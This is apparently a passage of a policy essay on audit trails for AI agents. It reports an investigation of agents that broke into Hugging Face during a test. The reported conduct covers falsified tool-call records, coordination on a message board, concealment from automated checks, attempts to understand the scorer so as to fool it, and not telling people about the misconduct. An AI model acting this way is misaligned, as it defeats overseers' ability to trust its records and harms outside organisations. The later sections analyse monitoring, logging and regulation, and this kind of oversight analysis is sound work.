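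Some agents succeeded in falsifying records, but only in a limited way. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls with falsified entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of this kind. They found no agent that used a false entry to pass its task or to hide a large part of its work.

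The 7% figure is probably too low. The AI analysts missed several falsified transcripts that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board, and more careful falsifications would be harder to detect. The investigators reasonably argue that they would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate severity if agents had gone much further, but this doesn't prove that none did.

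OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false tool results, and the investigators describe these transcripts as the real ones, as opposed to the log files that agents could edit on their own machines.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use another record that the false entries never reached. They could also be true if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. The two reports agree on that point, since Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to rewrite earlier entries but none that succeeded. But OpenAI doesn't limit its statement to that case. If its monitors read the same transcripts that the investigators received, the statement is wrong for at least 96 of them.

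The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside their task. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing, for each false entry in the 96 transcripts, what the monitor received and what a separate record from outside the agent's machine shows. Until it does, auditors should not assume that its monitors saw the true results.

The agents planned the tests openly in their reasoning and commented on the results, so an auditor can use the reasoning to show that the action record is wrong. Usually an auditor has to do the opposite and use the actions to check the reasoning. A hash chain would not have helped here, because the record's entries were false from the start.

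Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. This is odd, because a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen the reasoning too. The researchers don't know why the agents ignored this, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the agents had not learned to take into account who reads it. If that is right, the reasoning remained useful as evidence partly because of a training policy.

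### Which questions the records answered

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six came from METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

| Question | Answer | Main records | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts | Whether a few agents outside the set used other models |
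| What were their instructions? | To break into a target using only the specified flaw | Transcripts | Whether training in teamwork led agents to treat each other's requests as instructions |
| What did they do, in what order? | The main steps are clear | Transcripts, message board, both companies' timelines | Why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12 |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and many knew that the attack was outside their task | Raw reasoning | How to rank their motives |
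| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Raw reasoning, false entries | Whether subtler concealment escaped the search |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects involving hundreds of agents | Message board | What they sent through other channels |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, mainly through impossible tasks | Test results, message board | How many tasks were truly impossible |

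The last answer has the strongest numerical support. OpenAI reports that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. An unsolved task may still be possible, but the pattern strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck.

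The agents' motives are less certain than either report suggests. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so they could fool it. Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI analyst judged that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The records support the claim that most agents had both motives much more strongly than they support any ranking of the two.

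The investigators might have learned more by replaying the agents' decisions with one thing changed, for example by telling some agents how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still joined the attack. But they could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company. OpenAI appears to have kept the weights, so it could still allow a controlled replay later.

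The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is also uncertain. AI analysts searched for deception and found little, but the investigators warn that they could have missed clearer cases, especially if there were only a few. They have stronger evidence that the agents did not seek help. Between three and six agents considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none of them did.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so some of the evidence appears only in paraphrase. The investigators say their report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the transcripts.

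### How long the evidence has to last

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies matched their records nine days after the first breach, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would still have had nearly all the relevant logs.

An AI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to discover. The agent accessed the portal in June 2026, the access was discovered in August, and notification followed in September. At least 32 days passed between access and discovery (June 30 to August 1), so a log that keeps entries for 30 days would already have lost the relevant ones. Notification came at least 63 days after the access.

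The later date matters most to the organisation whose system an agent entered. The agent's developer can preserve its transcripts as soon as it discovers the access, but the other organisation may not know to keep anything until it is notified. If its access logs have expired by then, it can't compare them with the developer's account and has to rely on the developer to say which pages the agent opened and what it read. The dates of the Medicare case don't settle either point. The matching on July 20 worked because Hugging Face still had its own records and had already begun to examine them.

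A company that runs agents can reduce this problem by warning an affected organisation as soon as it has a credible suspicion, without waiting to finish its own investigation. The first message can be short, with the dates, the accounts and network addresses involved, and a request to preserve all logs from that period.

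## Choosing which channels to allow and what records to require

An investigator can use only the records that someone chose to keep before the incident. Developers make that choice when they design a model, and companies make it when they connect agents to each other and to their own systems. Regulators can set limits for both. All three have to judge whether a channel that people can't read saves enough time or money, or adds enough capability, to justify the loss of evidence.

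### The same shortcut in two systems

Suppose a company runs a search assistant that gives employees links to internal documents and a payments system that pays suppliers. In each system, one agent gathers information and hands it to another that uses it, 1,000 times a day. The company could replace the text in either system's handoffs with a KV cache. For illustration, I assume that a cache saves €0.02 per handoff. I also assume that it doesn't make the answers more accurate, since Cheng and colleagues found little sign that a cache's content improves benchmark scores.

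The main cost comes from mistakes that people would have caught if they could have read the handoff:

extra loss per handoff = mistake rate × (share caught with text − share caught with a cache) × loss per mistake

One search handoff in 1,000 leads to a wrong answer. Employees can open the linked document whichever channel the agents use, so the share of wrong answers they catch falls only from 90% to 80%. Each one they miss wastes €10 of someone's time. The extra loss per handoff is 0.001 × 0.10 × €10, or a tenth of a cent.

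Payment mistakes are much rarer, at one in 50,000 handoffs. But reviewers who can't read the handoff catch only 50% of them instead of 90%, and each missed mistake costs €12,400. The extra loss is about €0.10 per handoff, five times the saving. Investigating each wrong payment also costs the company €200 if the handoff was text and €5,000 if it takes an expert and many replays.

| Per year | Search assistant | Payments agent |
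|---|---|---|
| Saving from 365,000 handoffs | €7,300 | €7,300 |
| Mistakes | 365 | 7.3 |
| Extra mistakes missed with a cache | 36.5 | 2.9 |
| Extra losses | €365 | €36,200 |
| Extra cost of investigations | None | €18,100 |
| Net result of using a cache | Gain of €6,900 | Loss of €47,000 |

The company should therefore allow the cache for search and keep text for payments. The least certain numbers are the shares of mistakes caught. The company can estimate them by planting mistakes in both versions and counting how many its staff find.

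A check outside the agents could make the cache the better choice for payments. Suppose the payment service refuses any account that isn't in the supplier register, and this stops 98% of the mistakes whichever channel the agents use. Reading the handoff then adds little protection, and the cache comes out about €6,200 ahead. But the check wouldn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice or paying for goods that never arrived, so the company needs to repeat the calculation for each kind of mistake.

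These averages also treat mistakes as independent. A single planted instruction or software fault could affect every handoff for a week, or 7,000 payments. If the handoffs were text messages, someone reading a few of them might notice the problem on the first day. A company that uses caches for payments needs another way to limit the damage, such as a cap on the agent's total daily payments.

If the company allows a cache, it should keep what it needs to recompute the cache later. It should also record who accepted the loss of evidence, why, and when they will review the decision. A new model or permission could change whether the loss is acceptable.

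The company's calculation leaves out losses to others. OpenAI's agents were working on an OpenAI test when they broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how closely OpenAI monitored the agents. A regulator may therefore have good reason to require more records than a company would choose to keep.

### Whether to restrict unreadable reasoning

Even the strongest supporters of readable reasoning mostly don't propose banning latent reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until methods for reading internal states provide similar insight. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

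Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability when they decide whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer could return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chooses an architecture without monitorable reasoning could explain the decision in the model's system card. Winter (2026) takes a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability.

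Korbak and colleagues also give one of the better arguments against an absolute rule that developers preserve written reasoning in its current form. Developers might be able to make models safer by rewarding good reasoning steps, even though this could make the reasoning less informative. If models became much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, they say, a developer might reasonably accept the trade.

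A stricter approach would make monitorability a condition for building more capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It proposes that the criteria for the first threshold focus on monitorability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require. The plan would restrict latent reasoning only if it made a model too hard to monitor. OpenAI has not said how monitorable a model would have to be.

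OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every p is one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Better predictors score lower. OpenAI's research has linked better prediction to better reasoning without written text, so perplexity tracks one cause of the monitoring problem. But according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

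Another position is to allow opaque reasoning where someone can check the outcome. OpenAI came close to this when it released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor but violated safety restrictions less often in other tests. The case for this position is strong when the check is quick and independent, such as comparing an account number against a supplier register, but weak when nobody knows the right answer, as with a safety experiment that an agent might deliberately run badly.

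Some people would rely mostly on permissions, containment and action logs, because written reasoning can mislead. Kahn's comparison of agents with human employees supports this view. Korbak and colleagues accept part of the premise, warning that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning.

The best reply is that containment fails too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Stricter security also caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

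These positions are mostly compatible for the company with the payments agent. It needs permissions and action logs whatever the agent writes, and it can treat readable reasoning as extra evidence. The positions conflict when a developer can get more capability only by making reasoning less readable. Better action logs don't resolve that conflict, because they can't replace evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

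### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has made the most detailed commitments on these questions. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

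The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several guidelines that affect audit records:

- The automated graders that award rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.
- Developers should keep transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in storage that allows nobody to change a file after writing it.
- A live monitor should be able to page someone and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.
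- Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which work must stop.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI's staff or customers use a finished model. A company that buys access to a model therefore can't rely on the guidelines to protect its own records.

Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning helps to keep it informative. OpenAI already aimed to do this, but disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

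Both companies apparently did this by accident, so a promise to follow the rule isn't enough. Developers should log exactly what each grader received. An assessor could then search those inputs for reasoning text instead of relying on the developer's account of how it designed the training.

In November, OpenAI said it evaluates monitorability during training and before release, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. It also said it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. As described, the reviews leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, because it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group.

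### What an outsider can verify

OpenAI began letting outside assessors examine some of its claims in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the agreements it signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work is the most relevant to audit trails. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. Apollo will have access to training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems.

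Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

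Zvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replies that its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

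| OpenAI's claim or commitment | What an outsider can check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Graders don't see the reasoning | An assessor can search the graders' inputs, if OpenAI provides them | Whether the set of inputs is complete |
| Nobody can change stored transcripts | An assessor can inspect the storage settings and try to alter a test file | Whether an entry was false when the system wrote it |
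| Reasoning would reveal subversion | The public can read Apollo's report | Any evidence that OpenAI removes |
| Perplexity figures show its progress | Anyone can read the published figures | The figures themselves, which come from internal code |
| It publishes cases of misconduct by models | Outsiders can compare the reports with incidents that others found | Incidents that nobody outside OpenAI saw |

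OpenAI made the last of these commitments on September 16, when it published six reports of unauthorised behaviour by its models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. This standard is reasonably broad, but OpenAI decides which incidents meet it. OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after others reported them publicly, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

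Buyers could compare companies' monitorability claims directly if every developer had to run the same tests with the same monitor. A standards body could require this. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most specific rules on logs, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the company using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would have covered the delay in notification in the Medicare case.

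Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before it informs the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule supports copying records before repairing a machine.

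In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers fits neither category, so these rules probably won't apply to it. The company using it will still need payment records under accounting and tax law, but those records don't have to show why the agent chose an account.

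Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties and can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show they comply. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and requires developers to keep the related documentation for at least five years. It mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure but does not require it.

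California and New York have laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. Under California's law, a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that can't read its model's reasoning may have trouble recognising that it has an incident to report.

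| Rule | Main duty | Must the records be understandable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Record events; keep logs for at least six months | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | The report has to make sense, but the article sets no standard for the logs |
| EU code of practice | Report serious incidents; keep documentation for five years | No rule that reasoning be readable |
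| California's frontier AI law | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal to tell workers about it. The notice doesn't give workers a record of how the AI reached its result.

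Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring readable logs. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret their output. Where relevant, the systems' instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider that supplied an encrypted cache with no way to interpret it would struggle to meet this duty. But the article doesn't require that a person be able to read every step of the system's reasoning, so a good log of inputs, actions and results might be enough.

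People can also have a right to an explanation, separate from any duty to keep logs. Article 86 of the Act gives this right to people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a similar rule for significant decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure it had actually used, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

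The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. An auditor can find this out by replaying the decision with one fact changed, even if nobody can read the system's reasoning. For this kind of explanation, keeping everything needed for a replay may therefore give the company more legal protection than keeping an untested written rationale.

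OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out one process for the company's duties under the California law and the EU AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That limit matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

OpenAI also wants a national law in the United States. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do and says OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. A national law could require readable or replayable records for the riskiest uses, which the rules in the table don't.

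### Standards for AI logs

Formal standards could fill in details the laws leave open. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that OpenAI's framework draws on, requires an organisation to decide when its AI systems should record events, which at a minimum should be while they are in use. The standard covers how an organisation manages its systems, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular agent's log includes the number of the account it paid.

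International standards bodies have also been developing a standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970. OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are voluntary, partly overlap with it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The list of fields in such a standard could therefore influence what companies record more than the general wording of Article 12 does.

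Until then, a buyer can put its own requirements in a contract. For the payments agent, these could include the fields in the sample payment record and a test in which the supplier reconstructs a payment from the log alone. The test matters most, because a supplier could fill in every field and still leave an investigator unable to work out what happened.

### Privacy, deletion and trade secrets

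A good audit trail keeps a lot of data for a long time, but the GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than necessary. The EU AI Act partly resolves this conflict, because its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR also lets a company refuse to delete data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. A company that keeps everything indefinitely in case it proves useful would have a much weaker case for refusing.

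Written reasoning may contain guesses about people. A customer-service agent might write that a customer "seems to be ill" and never use the remark. The company would then hold sensitive information that the customer never provided, and the customer could ask to see it. The company can restrict access to reasoning more tightly than to action logs and delete it sooner, but it should suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident.

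Write-once storage makes deletion even harder, since the company can't remove one person's data from a file that nobody can change. The company can instead encrypt each customer's records with a separate key, store the keys elsewhere, and destroy a customer's key when it needs to delete their records. Nobody can then read those records, but the file and its hash remain, so the company can still show that nobody altered the log. The company should check that its regulator accepts this as deletion.

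A company can delete one customer's data from a cache only if it keeps a separate cache for each customer. If an agent processes 50 customers' emails together, the company can't remove one customer's data from the resulting numbers. It would have to delete the whole cache, including evidence about the other 49. This is another reason to keep the inputs separately and recompute the cache when someone needs it.

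Trade secrets are easier to reconcile with an audit, because an investigator can see records that the public can't. In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice said that a company claiming a trade secret should give the information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the full information for five years.

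These arrangements work well for text, but a regulator that received only a KV cache couldn't interpret it without the model that produced it, and the developer may regard that model's weights as its most valuable secret. The developer could instead run replays for the regulator on its own premises, if it still had the model. A company that allows opaque channels for important decisions should therefore get its provider to agree to keep each model version for as long as someone could dispute those decisions.
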